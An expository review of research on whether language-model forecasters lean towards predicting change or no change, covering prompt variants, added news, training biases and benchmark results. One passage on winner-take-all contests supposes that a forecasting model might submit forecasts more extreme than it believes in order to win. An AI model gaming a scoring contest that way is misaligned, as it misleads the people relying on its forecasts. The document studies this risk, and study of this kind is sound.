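*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared a one-sentence control prompt with 37 variants, most of which added one instruction. The study used 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved in December 2024 and four 2024 models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. None of the variants is specifically about the status quo, but several are close to it.

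| Instruction | Average forecast | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Control prompt | 45.3% | – |
| Think in terms of frequencies | 42.7% | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | 42.8% | −0.011 |
| Beware of anchoring | 44.1% | +0.001 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 45.8% | 0.000 |
| Beware of round numbers | 47.9% | +0.011 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | 47.6% | +0.030 |
| Propose several answers, then select one | 47.0% | +0.033 |

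Telling models to start from the base rate lowered the average forecast by 2.5 points and slightly improved accuracy. Telling them to think in frequencies also slightly improved accuracy. These gains were statistically significant in a simple analysis but not in the main one, which allowed for differences between questions and between models. Warning models about bias did not help. Telling them to use Bayesian reasoning, which also starts from a prior probability and adjusts it, made the forecasts clearly worse.

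Of the 37 variants, the five with the lowest average forecasts scored better than the control prompt, and the five with the highest average forecasts scored worse. We would expect this if the models gave events too much probability. But the paper doesn't give the share of questions that resolved "yes", so we can't calculate the signed bias.

Lower forecasts can't fully explain the improvement. If thinking in frequencies had only reduced every forecast by 2.6 points, a 0.014 improvement in the Brier score would require the original forecasts to have been about 28 points too high on average. If the improvement was real, the instruction probably also helped the models distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

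Schoenegger and colleagues combined the base-rate and frequency instructions in a second experiment, which added o1 and o1-mini. The average forecast dropped further, to 38.4%, but the Brier score improved by only 0.004, less than with either instruction alone in the first experiment.

Other prompts raised forecasts. One included three worked examples with answers of 65%, 40% and 55%, and the average forecast rose to 47.2%. Another, written by expert human forecasters, had the model restate the question as a statement that the event will happen, then estimate its odds under various conditions. The average forecast rose to 50%, and the Brier score was worse by 0.023. The restatement may have biased the model toward yes, but the prompt had too many other steps to tell.

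Supplying a base rate may also work better than asking a model to think of one. Cho and Koshiyama found that stating a base rate in the question removed the tilt in their scenarios. In the Metaculus survey, 40% of the top 15 prize winners said their bots calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the lower half of winners, though the stronger teams may have been more careful in other ways too.

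### Asking for several estimates

Another approach is to ask for several estimates at once, in the hope that the model will consider more possibilities. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested this on six set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Jhang compared asking the model for a single number with asking it for five estimates and averaging them using weights the model also supplied.

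One question described a keen hiker and birdwatcher and asked how likely it was that he drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2% when giving a single estimate. In the format with several weighted estimates, it gave five, ranging from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%. Their unweighted average was 2.3%. Estimates of an unlikely event have more room to spread upwards than downwards, so averaging several can inflate the forecast unless the model gives the high ones little weight.

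Jhang tested for a status quo effect with 32 everyday decisions. For each one, the model estimated the probability that one of two options was better for the person concerned. In some versions, Jhang told the model that one option was the current arrangement, that it had been chosen by chance, and that switching cost nothing. In others, one option was labeled a preselected default or an independent adviser's recommendation. Jhang moved each label from one option to the other to measure how much the label alone changed the model's estimate.

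The adviser's recommendation moved every set-up's answers by more than five points. The tests did not confirm any effect of the status quo or default labels, or any difference in those effects between the two answer formats. Jhang warns that this doesn't prove the labels had no effect. Among the earlier studies Jhang cites, one found that models preferred change on average and another found that they preferred the status quo. All of these results concern judgments about which option is better, not forecasts.

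Asking for several estimates also changed how much the models hedged, but the direction depended on the model. Jhang told the models that a particular outcome had occurred and then asked how likely it was. When asked for five estimates instead of one, gpt-oss-120b gave answers 10.7 points further from 100%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave answers 4.2 points closer. A follow-up tested four models on probability puzzles with calculable answers. The average error was 5.1 points when the prompt asked for a single number, 10.5 when it asked for five weighted estimates, and 0.8 when it asked the model to work through the arithmetic.

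### What added news does

Most serious AI forecasters search for news, which usually improves their forecasts. Metaculus cites a live test in which removing search made the Brier score 3.6 times worse. But news can also draw a forecast towards whatever journalists are writing about.

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four models 150 questions from prediction platforms, 25 on each of six subjects, with and without up to ten snippets of news published before each question opened. Averaged over all subjects, news raised GPT-5's accuracy from 63% to 66% but lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by two to four points. With news, all four models did better on finance and three did worse on entertainment. A single question changes a model's accuracy on a subject by four points, so most of the differences within subjects could be luck.

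Karkar and Chopra illustrate three kinds of mistake but don't count how often each occurred. In one example, a model forecast whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 two days later. Its forecast was 34% without news and 54% with news of record highs and optimistic analysts. The model had inferred from the news that the index was near 6,000, so the index had to rise by about 0.8%. If daily changes have a standard deviation of about 1%, the chance of such a rise in two days is roughly 28%. The index did finish below 6,050, but the 54% was probably much too high regardless of the outcome.

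Their example of a rumour is less convincing. The question was whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. Karkar and Chopra say that headlines about possible increases switched the model's answer from "no" to "yes". In the full response in their appendix, the answer is still "no", though the probability of "yes" rose from 12% to 42%. The snippets also included reports that the tariffs had already reached 145%. A forecaster who learned that should have raised the probability considerably, and 42% wasn't necessarily too high just because tariffs stayed below the threshold.

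In the third example, news moved the forecast towards the null outcome. The question was whether applications to MATS, a research training programme, would open in March. The search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials. The probability fell from 58% to 35%, but applications did open in March.

### Why a search rarely finds that nothing happened

More generally, we should expect news to favour change because newspapers rarely report that something hasn't happened. A search engine makes this worse because it looks for pages that match the query. Karkar and Chopra used the question itself as the query, so a question about higher tariffs would tend to find articles about higher tariffs. If there has been no news on the topic for months, the search may still return ten old or loosely related articles, which don't directly show the model that recent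 news is missing.

A model can respond correctly to every article and still overpredict events if it doesn't lower its forecast when there is no news. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening, and rumours appear beforehand in 90% of the cases where it will happen and 40% of those where it won't. The forecast should rise to 10.6% if there are rumours and fall to 0.9% if there are none. If a forecaster raises its forecast correctly when there are rumours but stays at 5% when there are none, its forecasts will average 7.4%, almost one and a half times the true rate.

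To avoid this, a forecaster has to estimate what it would have found if the event were coming. It could search for the last time an official confirmed the current position, or check a regularly updated record, such as a central bank's list of rate decisions, where an entry that shows no change is itself evidence.

Regular data can still have mixed effects. In the study by Nemkova and colleagues, the death counts and news nearly halved GPT-4's error in Iran but also reduced the share of correct labels derived from its estimates from 75% to 52%. The estimates were more accurate on average, but they now crossed the thresholds between labels, often at the wrong time. In Nemkova's 22-country study, by contrast, adding event counts made both models predict fewer escalations.

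### Whether models move when the evidence doesn't

In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) tested how news changes a forecast. They paired Metaculus questions with news articles, 1,613 pairs in all, and had small open models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) forecast each question before and after seeing the article. They then compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in the human crowd's forecast over the same period. These models are far weaker than current forecasting systems, so the results are useful mainly for what they show about the method.

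Overall, the models changed their forecasts too little. But they also often failed to identify when a forecast should stay the same, and changed theirs when the crowd had not.

The answer format may explain part of both findings. The models rated likelihood from 1 to 10, so their forecasts could change only in steps of about ten percentage points. Yuan and colleagues counted any change in the crowd's forecast as a movement, however small. If the crowd moved from 32% to 34%, a model that sensibly kept the same rating was counted as wrong about the direction. The two forecasts also came from separate runs with some randomness, so a model's rating could change by chance even if the article made no difference.

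When Yuan and colleagues instead asked whether the article should move the forecast up, down or not at all ("still"), the two larger reasoning models strongly favoured "still". Their agreement with the crowd rose from 34% to 49% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 35% to 47% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Given the same news, the models seemed reluctant to change their forecasts in this format but prone to unnecessary changes in the other.

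The preference for "still" weakened when the models saw every article so far instead of only the latest. In cases where the crowd hadn't moved, the 7-billion-parameter model answered "up" 278 times with every article and 221 times with only the latest. This may be partly because Yuan and colleagues searched for news around the times when Metaculus users posted comments, which people tend to do when they think something has happened. A longer series of articles therefore gave the model more developments but left out the quiet weeks between them.

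## How training could tilt forecasts towards or away from change

A model's forecast depends on the wording of the question, the news supplied with it, and tendencies the model acquired in training. Developers first train a base model to continue text from an enormous collection. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, and some researchers train it further on forecasting questions that have already resolved. Researchers can measure the effect of either later step directly by comparing the model before and after it. Measuring the effect of the original text in the same way would require training a second large model on a different scientific literature, so claims about that effect are still mostly conjecture.

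### Null results missing from the training text

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) collects estimates of how much journals' preference for positive results distorts the published record that models learn from. In one comparison from psychology, 96% of 152 ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the results. Researchers may tend to use registered reports for riskier hypotheses, which would explain part of the difference. Lee also cites a study of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, which found that researchers wrote up only about a third of their null results.

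A forecaster who learns from ordinary papers that 96% of hypotheses succeed has a good base rate for predicting what the next ordinary paper will report, but a bad one for predicting how the next experiment will turn out.

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes a measure called the "null result gap":

null result gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share of published hypotheses that are true

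Chauhan illustrates the gap for psychology as 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. The 0.36 comes from a project that repeated 100 psychology studies and confirmed about 36% of them. A repeat study can miss a real effect, so more than 36% of the hypotheses may be true, which would make the gap smaller. Chauhan also estimates gaps of about 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology, and warns that all three gaps are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

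Despite its name, the gap leaves out unpublished null results. Suppose researchers test 100 hypotheses, of which 40 are true, and every experiment gives the right answer. They publish all 40 positive results but only 20 of the 60 null results. The gap is zero because every published result is correct. Yet 67% of the published hypotheses are true, compared with 40% of those tested. A model that took its base rate from the papers would overestimate it by 27 percentage points.

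Chauhan argues that AI systems that do research could make the problem worse. A search finds supporting papers more easily than null results, a summary may leave out caveats, and an automated reviewer may prefer confident claims. Chauhan gives these steps multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, whose product is 2.18. The multipliers are rough assumptions based on related studies, not measurements of a working system. Multiplying the psychology gap by 2.18 gives 1.22, but a difference between two shares can't exceed 1. Chauhan therefore treats the result as an index, which doesn't measure how many percentage points too high a forecast would be.

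The training text may also contain the information a model needs to correct for publication bias. For example, it includes papers about failed replications and the statistic, cited by Lee, that over 90% of drug candidates entering clinical trials are never approved. Only a test can show whether a model's forecasts reflect these overall figures or the individual success stories.

### Do models overestimate success in clinical trials?

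Lee proposes such a test but has not run it. Researchers would select 200 to 500 completed trials from the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov. They would give several models only the information available at the start of each trial, such as the drug, the disease and the design, and ask for its probability of success. Lee expects the models to give high probabilities to trials that failed.

That result alone would not show a bias, because it sorts the trials by outcome. The researchers would need the signed bias over all the trials, and they would need trials whose results could not have been in the models' training data.

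Lee also proposes adding records of similar trials to the prompt, using only successes, only failures, or both. Lee predicts that adding only successes would make the forecasts worse. Lee suggests checking, too, whether models make larger errors in medical fields with stronger publication bias. This would help identify the cause, since a general yes-bias should be about the same in every field.

In an earlier study that comes close to the main test, Yu (2024) asked several models to predict whether clinical trials would succeed. GPT-4o labelled 93% of the successful trials as successes, but also 79% of the failed ones. The published scores imply that it predicted success for 86% to 89% of all the trials, while between 52% and 70% succeeded.

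Lee expects this pattern, but labels can exaggerate a bias, as in the conflict studies. A bias towards answering "yes" could produce the same pattern, regardless of what the scientific literature looked like.

*CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and took more care to check that they couldn't have seen the results. The researchers searched the web and kept only trials with no sign of results before a cutoff date. Most questions asked whether a treatment would do significantly better than a comparator, such as a placebo. On these questions in the summer 2025 set, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both had a balanced accuracy of about 74%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share correct among "yes" cases and the share correct among "no" cases. It doesn't show whether a model predicted too many successes or too few, because either error can produce the same score.

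Wang and colleagues also tried giving the models extra evidence. In preliminary tests, adding animal and observational studies consistently made the predictions worse. Adding results from about 15 similar completed trials helped a little in most cases. This fits Lee's theory, since published laboratory findings can be unreliable. In a project that Chauhan cites, researchers could reproduce only 11 of 53 landmark preclinical cancer studies. But evidence from animals may also be less relevant to patients.

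The best recent evidence about inflated effects comes from economics. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans researchers had registered before their studies and asked how large the effects would be. The results first became public after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a mean squared error of 0.021, measured in squared standard deviations of the outcome. Always predicting zero, the no-change baseline for an experiment, had a mean squared error of 0.040.

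Vivalt also fitted lines to the forecasts and the reported effects, with a slope of 0.86 for Astra and 0.90 for Claude Fable 5. If these lines predict the reported effect from the forecast, as in Vivalt's other comparisons, then when Astra's forecast was 0.10 standard deviations higher, the reported effect was on average about 0.086 higher. Astra's larger forecasts were therefore somewhat too large, but by much less than the two- to threefold exaggeration in simulated experiments.

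This may understate the inflation. The registered plans yielded 14,103 possible questions, but Vivalt could match only 5,307 to a reported result. If the papers tended to leave out null results, real effects made up a larger share of the matched questions than of the plans, which would make high forecasts look more accurate. The forecasts were of the size of each effect, not the probability that a treatment does nothing.

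### What post-training did in OptimismBench

The most direct measurements of post-training's effect come from *OptimismBench*. Cho and Koshiyama added a model's percentage probabilities for a good outcome and the matching bad one, then subtracted 100 to get a measure they call Skew. The scenarios covered subjects such as study, business and health, and reasonable answers lay between 20% and 80%. They asked each model every question five to ten times.

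Fourteen models had a positive Skew, which the paper calls optimism, ranging from +4.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had a negative Skew. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1.

To isolate the effect of post-training, Cho and Koshiyama compared base models with post-trained versions of the same models. Most pairs came from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families.

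| Model | Skew of base model | Skew after post-training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |

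Post-training lowered the score in all five Qwen pairs and raised it in all four Llama pairs. It also raised the score by 53.5 points in the one pair from Google's Gemma family.

The direction therefore seems to depend on how each company does its post-training. But the nine pairs are weaker evidence than they look, because models from the same company share data and methods, and because the two larger Llama base models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Qwen's training rewards truthfulness while Llama's rewards helpfulness.

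According to the paper, post-training "compresses" the bias in the Qwen models. The scores support this for only three of the five. The scores for the 1.7B and 4B models ended further from zero than they started, as did those for three of the four Llama models.

All this is only indirect evidence about null outcomes, because the scenarios contrast good outcomes with bad ones rather than change with no change. A good outcome can be a change, such as a new business succeeding, or no change, such as a patient staying well. An overly optimistic model would overestimate the probability of change in the first case and underestimate it in the second.

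Sonnet's answers averaged about 43% for the good outcomes and 49% for the bad ones. The paper concludes that Sonnet underestimates opportunities, but without real outcomes nobody can tell whether 43% was too low. The answers show only that Sonnet, like PaLM 2, gave the two outcomes too little combined probability.

Stating a base rate removed the tilt in all the models. But the 15 scenarios that stated one, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, mainly test whether a model can repeat a number and subtract it from 100. A real forecaster also has to adjust the base rate for the case at hand, and that adjustment can bring back a bias. In the main scenarios, replacing one sentence of unfavourable background with a favourable one raised GPT-5.4's estimates by about 20 points and Sonnet's by about 26.

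### The base rate a model learns from resolved questions

Training on resolved questions gives a model direct feedback on its forecasts. A common reward is the negative Brier score. On average, it is highest when the forecast equals the true probability, so the reward itself doesn't tilt forecasts towards or away from change. For an event with a 10% chance, the average penalty is 0.09 for a forecast of 10%, 0.10 for a forecast of 0% and 0.13 for a forecast of 30%.

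But the model also learns how often its training questions resolve "yes". When it has little information about a question, its best forecast is the "yes" share among similar training questions. If that share is much higher than among the questions it gets in actual use, the model will overpredict events even though it learned correctly from its training set.

Suppose 40% of the training questions resolved "yes" but only 10% do so in use, and the model forecasts 60%. The correction uses odds, which are the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no":

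- The forecast of 60% means odds of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5.
- The training base rate of 40% means odds of 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.667.
- The evidence about this question has therefore multiplied the odds by 1.5 / 0.667 = 2.25.
- The base rate in use is 10%, or odds of 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.111.
- Multiplying by the same 2.25 gives odds of 0.25, and a probability of 0.25 / 1.25 = 20%.

The same steps turn a forecast of 40% into 10%, and one of 80% into 40%.

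This correction assumes that an event which is about to happen produces the same signs in use as in training. It also assumes that the model hasn't already adjusted for the difference in base rates. A model trained on both sport and coups may have learned a separate base rate for each, in which case it will already give low forecasts when people ask it only about coups. Before applying the correction, a user can check the model's average forecast on the new questions. If it is already close to 10%, the correction would make the forecasts too low.

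Wrongly resolved questions can also teach a model to overpredict rare events. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for generated questions that software resolved by searching the web. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1%, and 3% of yes answers and 3% of no answers are recorded wrongly. The event would then appear to happen in about 4% of cases in the training data (0.01 × 0.97 + 0.99 × 0.03), and the model would learn a forecast about four times too high.

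### How training produced forecasts of exactly 0 and 1

Other training problems push forecasts towards the extremes. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 Polymarket questions, with news headlines in the prompt and the Brier score as the reward. When they used a standard training method without safeguards, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the 0–10% or 90–100% range, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press appearance, the model described the probability as "almost zero" and answered 0.000.

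This could happen because of the training method, GRPO, even though the Brier score rewards true probabilities. For each question, the model generates several answers. GRPO subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes small and large differences in reward count equally.

Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and the model answers 0% twice and 10% twice. The 0% answers score 0.01 better if nothing happens and 0.19 worse if the event happens. Over ten such questions, they gain 0.01 nine times and lose 0.19 once, so without the division they do worse overall. With the division, each gain counts as much as the loss, so training pushes the model towards 0%.

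This kind of training makes a model too confident in whichever outcome is more likely. For a rare event, the more likely outcome is that nothing happens, so the model can underpredict change.

When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, the share of forecasts in the extreme ranges fell to 7.9%, but some of the model's answers switched between English and Chinese or contained gibberish. The researchers then penalized such text and missing explanations, and trained on a larger set of questions. In that run, 13.1% of the forecasts were in the extreme ranges, and fewer were at zero.

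A low forecast can be right, since many events have a chance below 10%, but a forecast of exactly zero is wrong for anything that could still happen. Training on outcomes improved the overall scores. On 1,265 new questions, training on the larger set without the division lowered the model's Brier score from 0.215 to 0.192 and its calibration error from 8.9 to 5.4 points. Neither measure shows whether the remaining errors came from forecasts that were too high or too low.

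Repeating questions during training also encourages extreme forecasts. Turtel and colleagues showed the model each question only once, in order of date, because on a second pass it could remember the outcome. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a coin toss. Once the model has learned that a particular toss came up heads, a forecast of 100% for heads earns a better reward than 50%, although 50% was the right forecast.

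Lee and colleagues suggest using prediction-market prices in training as well as outcomes. They describe how Halawi and colleagues accepted forecasts that were up to 15 percentage points closer to the outcome than the market price was. If the market price was 60% and the event happened, any forecast from 60% to 75% was accepted. This discourages a model from answering 0% or 100%, but it also passes on any bias in the market. In the test of PaLM 2, the average market price was about seven percentage points too high.

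### Training questions written from news articles

Prediction platforms have a limited number of resolved questions, so researchers also generate questions automatically. Turtel and colleagues added 100,000 generated questions in their larger training run. Questions written from news reports tend to resolve "yes", so a model trained on them without correction would learn too high a base rate for change.

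One remedy is to alter a question's details so that the answer becomes "no", but Paleka and colleagues consider this only a partial fix. Even simple classifiers answered more than 80% of one such set of questions correctly, apparently because the wording gave away the answer. Paleka and colleagues also estimate that more than 90% of the questions in this set were too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. A model trained on such questions could learn to recognise the altered ones without becoming better at forecasting.

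Even if nobody could tell the altered questions from the originals, the researcher would still choose the base rate. With one altered question for every original, half the training answers are "yes". If only 10% of answers are "yes" when the model is used, the odds calculation turns a forecast of 50% into 10%. So a balanced training set doesn't make a model neutral between change and no change.

Lee and colleagues propose creating training data by inventing news about outcomes that didn't occur. A researcher would keep the real articles up to a date when the result was still uncertain, then have a language model write the later ones as if events had gone the other way. For a successful rocket launch, these might describe engine trouble and then a failure. The researcher would use a model's forecast at that date to keep the share of each outcome realistic. But if that model already overpredicted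 change, the new training set would have the same bias.

Public databases are a simpler source of null outcomes. A database of economic statistics has an entry for every month, including months when nothing changed, whether or not newspapers reported them. Lee and colleagues recommend using economic, health and weather data for this purpose. But a model trained on data from a short period could learn base rates that don't hold in other periods. For example, base rates learned during an economic boom could be wrong in a recession.

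Questions drawn from the news don't have to resolve mostly "yes". In Turtel's 2026 comparison of scoring rules, which also used such questions, only 28.5% of the test questions resolved "yes". Writing each question from an article published before the outcome helps, because the writer can then ask about developments that never happen.

### Contests that reward only the winner

Developers may also keep the forecasting systems that rank highest in contests. Paleka and colleagues point out that a contest that rewards only first place gives entrants a reason to submit forecasts more extreme than they believe. They quote the winner of one 2022 contest, who admitted choosing answers to "maximize my probability of winning" rather than to make each one as accurate as possible.

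In an imagined contest, 50 entrants forecast ten unrelated events, each with a 10% chance of happening. Forty-nine honestly answer 10% to every question, and one answers 0%. The honest entrants have the better Brier score on average, 0.09 against 0.10. But there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of the events happens, and then the entrant who answered 0% wins outright. An honest entrant can at best tie for first with the other 48.

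In this example, the contest rewards overconfidence in the null outcome. But if most entrants answer 0% to every question, betting on change gives a better chance of winning. Someone who answers 100% to one question and 0% to the other nine will beat those entrants whenever that one event happens, which is one time in ten.

Gambling is more attractive when many questions depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues give the example of answering questions about 2025 before the 2024 US presidential election. An honest forecaster would allow for either candidate winning, but one who wanted only to come first could answer every question as if a particular candidate were certain to win. If the election was a toss-up, this strategy would be equally likely to produce excellent or terrible forecasts.

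Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether language models currently do this. A model could also come first without any such strategy if its biases happened to suit one season's events. The researchers recommend testing forecasters on several separate periods. The entrant who answers 0% to everything has a 35% chance of winning one contest of ten questions, but only about a 4% chance of winning three in a row.

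## Whether the best current forecasters still show the bias

Most measurements of the bias come from older models or from models that forecast without searching for news. The leading forecasters in late 2026 are specialised systems that search, combine several forecasts and often correct the result. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judges that they equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind. That judgement is based on evidence about accuracy, and there is much less evidence on whether these systems still expect too much to happen.

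### Parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench poses yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Software generates half of them from time series, such as conflict counts and share prices, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. It compares models with the median forecast of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives the final forecast. A test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate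 gave a p-value of 0.41, which is consistent with equal accuracy but doesn't establish it.

The human forecasts are also old. The institute last collected them in 2024 and uses statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, while its own discuss questions in teams. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, since it provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, but the institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

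Entrants can see the market price on market questions, which is a bigger problem for judging the direction of bias. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt and typically differed from them by half a percentage point. According to *The copier line*, an August 2026 analysis, 442 of 527 ForecastBench entrants scored worse than the price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it. A system that copies the price also copies the market's bias, even if the underlying model would have forecast very differently on its own.

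### The Metaculus contests

Metaculus compares a team of leading bots with ten professional forecasters on questions whose answers are not yet known. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b / p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. A negative score means the professionals did better.

The bots' average score against the professionals rose from −20.03 in spring 2025 to −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26 for summer 2026, with a p-value of 0.935. That p-value implies a standard error of about three points, so the bots could have been about six points worse than the professionals or six points better. Professionals still took the top four places on the individual leaderboard.

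In spring, the bots did better than the professionals on 21 numeric questions, averaging +3.47, but worse on 63 yes-or-no questions, averaging −2.51. These samples are small, but the near-tie was partly due to the numeric questions, so it doesn't show that the bots had caught up at predicting whether events would happen.

### How equal scores can hide a bias

The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but Metaculus notes that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Hedging by the bots could produce this pattern. Suppose the professionals give 5% to each of many unlikely events and the bots give 10%. The professionals gain 5.4 points on the bots each time an event doesn't occur and lose 69.3 points to them each time one does. If 7% of the events occur, the teams' average scores differ by only 0.2 points, even though the bots' forecasts are three percentage points too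 high and the professionals' are two percentage points too low.

The Brier score penalizes a small bias just as lightly, because it squares errors. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, so about two months of progress would offset a bias of five percentage points on every question.

Neither the July announcement nor Metaculus's spring report compares the average forecast with the share of questions that resolved "yes", and neither includes calibration curves or separate scores for "yes" and "no" outcomes. The published results therefore don't show whether the leading systems are biased toward either answer.

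The best bot in an older contest, held in late 2024, combined three forecasts from GPT-4o with five from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dropped the two most extreme and averaged the rest. Metaculus reports that its average forecast was 50% on questions that resolved "yes" and 26 points lower on those that resolved "no". About a third of the questions resolved "yes", so its overall average was about 33%, almost exactly matching the share that did, but with roughly a hundred questions, luck could hide a bias of several points.

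This result differs from Spiro's, where GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet gave "yes" too much probability when they answered without search. The questions were different, and the bot's maker had also told its models that they had been overconfident and that 35% of Metaculus questions resolve "yes". The good average may be due more to that instruction than to the models' own judgement.

In its largest disagreements with the professionals, the bot always gave "yes" a lower probability than they did. On the five questions where it did worst against them and the five where it did best, as listed by Metaculus, the bot gave "yes" between 3% and 37%, while the professionals gave it at least 60%. One of these questions was whether Nvidia would end 2024 as the world's most valuable company. The bot gave this 3% because it put the company's value at $1.2 trillion when it was $3.6 trillion. A forecaster can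 therefore be right on average and still make large errors in both directions. This bot missed strong evidence for "yes" on some questions, and must have been too high on others for its average to come out right.

A common safeguard can also make bots overestimate the chance of rare events. In a survey that Metaculus summarises, 38% of prize winners set a minimum and maximum for their bots' forecasts, which limits the damage when a bot misreads a question. A bot with a 2% minimum would give a one-in-a-thousand event at least twenty times its true probability. Ordinary contests would hardly reveal this error, because few of their questions concern events that rare.

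### What KalshiBench shows

Evidence from plain models is easier to find but can be hard to interpret. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, which uses questions from the American prediction market Kalshi. Without searching for news, five models answered 300 questions that closed in October and November 2025. For each question, they answered "yes" or "no" and gave their confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes".

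Nel concludes that all five models were overconfident. Only Claude Opus 4.5 did better than a constant forecast of 40%, the share of questions that resolved "yes". Its Brier score was 0.227, compared with about 0.24 for the constant forecast. GPT-5.2 seemed to do worst, with a calibration error of 39.5 points.

Much of GPT-5.2's error probably comes from a misunderstanding about what its numbers meant. It answered "yes" to only 69 questions but gave a number of 50 or more on 299. It had apparently reported its confidence in whichever answer it chose, so the analysis treated a confident "no" as a high probability of "yes". If so, its confidence averaged 80% and 65% of its answers were right, which still makes it overconfident, but by about 15 points.

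DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2 show signs of the same confusion, so the signed bias of these four models can't be calculated from the published figures. Claude's numbers are more usable, and average 44%, about four points above the share that resolved "yes". Luck could explain this difference. A few cases of the same confusion could also explain it, because Claude gave 50 or more on 123 questions but answered "yes" to only 109.

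Very low numbers are less ambiguous, since a model is unlikely to choose an answer in which it has less than 10% confidence. Four models gave such forecasts often enough to compare them with what happened:

| Model | Forecasts below 10% | Average of these forecasts | Share that resolved "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36 | 5% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10 | 5% | 20% |
| Kimi-K2 | 38 | 5% | 26% |
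| Qwen3-235B | 73 | 4% | 36% |

These models were much too confident when they gave "yes" a probability near zero. Halawi and colleagues found the opposite in their GPT-4 system, which rarely gave such low forecasts and was slightly too high when it did.

However, the table doesn't show a general leaning towards the null outcome. Claude was also too confident at the high end, where its forecasts averaged 95% but only 70% of the questions resolved "yes". Forecasts that are too extreme in both directions can be about right on average. And "no" often wasn't a null outcome, since 83 of the questions were about sport, where "no" may just mean the other team won.

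All five models answered "yes" less often than "yes" occurred, but this isn't evidence that they lean towards "no". A calibrated model can do the same if it always picks the likelier answer.

### How large the remaining bias could be

The September 2026 Brier score analysis by Li and colleagues also tested plain models. On recent questions, its four Claude models beat the constant baseline, the larger of its two Qwen models roughly matched it, and the smaller one did worse. Newer versions weren't reliably better. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1.

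Li and colleagues don't give the models' average forecasts, but one of their results limits how large the bias can be. They split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between forecasts and observed frequencies, so a lower value is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on how many questions resolved "yes". For Claude Opus on recent questions, reliability was 0.012, resolution was 0.034 and uncertainty was 0.215, which give a Brier score of 0.193.

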